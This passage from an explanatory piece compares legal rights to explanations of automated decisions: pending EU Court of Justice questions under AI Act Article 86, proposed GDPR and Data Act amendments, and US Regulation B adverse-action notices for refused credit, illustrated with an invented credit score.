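A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a dispute over a phone company's automatically generated bills, it asked whether customers could find out which algorithm had calculated the amounts, and whether judges could demand the source code. The law firm Covington, in *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), expected an answer by mid-2026. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, reported that this case and another were undecided in May, and thought that neither could succeed under Article 86 yet. The Court of Justice rejected the Sofia court's second request in the same dispute, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), because it did not sufficiently explain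 why an answer was necessary.

The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, national governments agreed their position on a package of amendments to EU data law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. Until they finish, the text that the Court interpreted in CK's case remains the law.

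Two of the proposals could affect explanations. The Commission wanted to revise the article on automated decisions, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that governments had apparently dropped the revision from an early draft. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arendt, describes a proposal on when companies may charge for requests for personal data, or refuse them as unfounded or excessive. The GDPR already allows this to some extent, but a broader definition of "excessive" could hurt people like CK, who have to use the right of access to get an explanation.

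The negotiations also cover trade secrets. The Data Act lets a manufacturer withhold device data in exceptional cases if it can show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. A 2026 Council of the EU paper identifies this exception as an important unresolved issue. If lawmakers widen it, the window owner could have trouble getting even her raw readings.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

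American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice. The notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot give as its reason only that she failed to reach the required score.

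The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. A lender that relied on a credit report must also name the agency that supplied it, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy, and she can dispute any errors.

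An American notice for the invented score of 54 might list "length of residence" and "area of residence", although a lender that scored people by area could face a discrimination claim. The applicant would learn about both factors, whereas the European letter mentioned only one. But she would not learn that moving up one band on either factor would have been enough.

The American system has practical advantages. Lenders must send a notice whether a person or a program made the decision, so an applicant does not have to prove that no human was involved. She also does not need to know about her right to an explanation before the lender contacts her. The European right can produce a much fuller answer, but CK had to ask for hers and then go to court.

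A lender could combine the two approaches by sending a notice, without being asked, that gives the main reasons and how much each one mattered. For the score of 54, this would take two lines: "In the next band for time at your address, your score would have been 60. In the next band for your area, it would have been 61."
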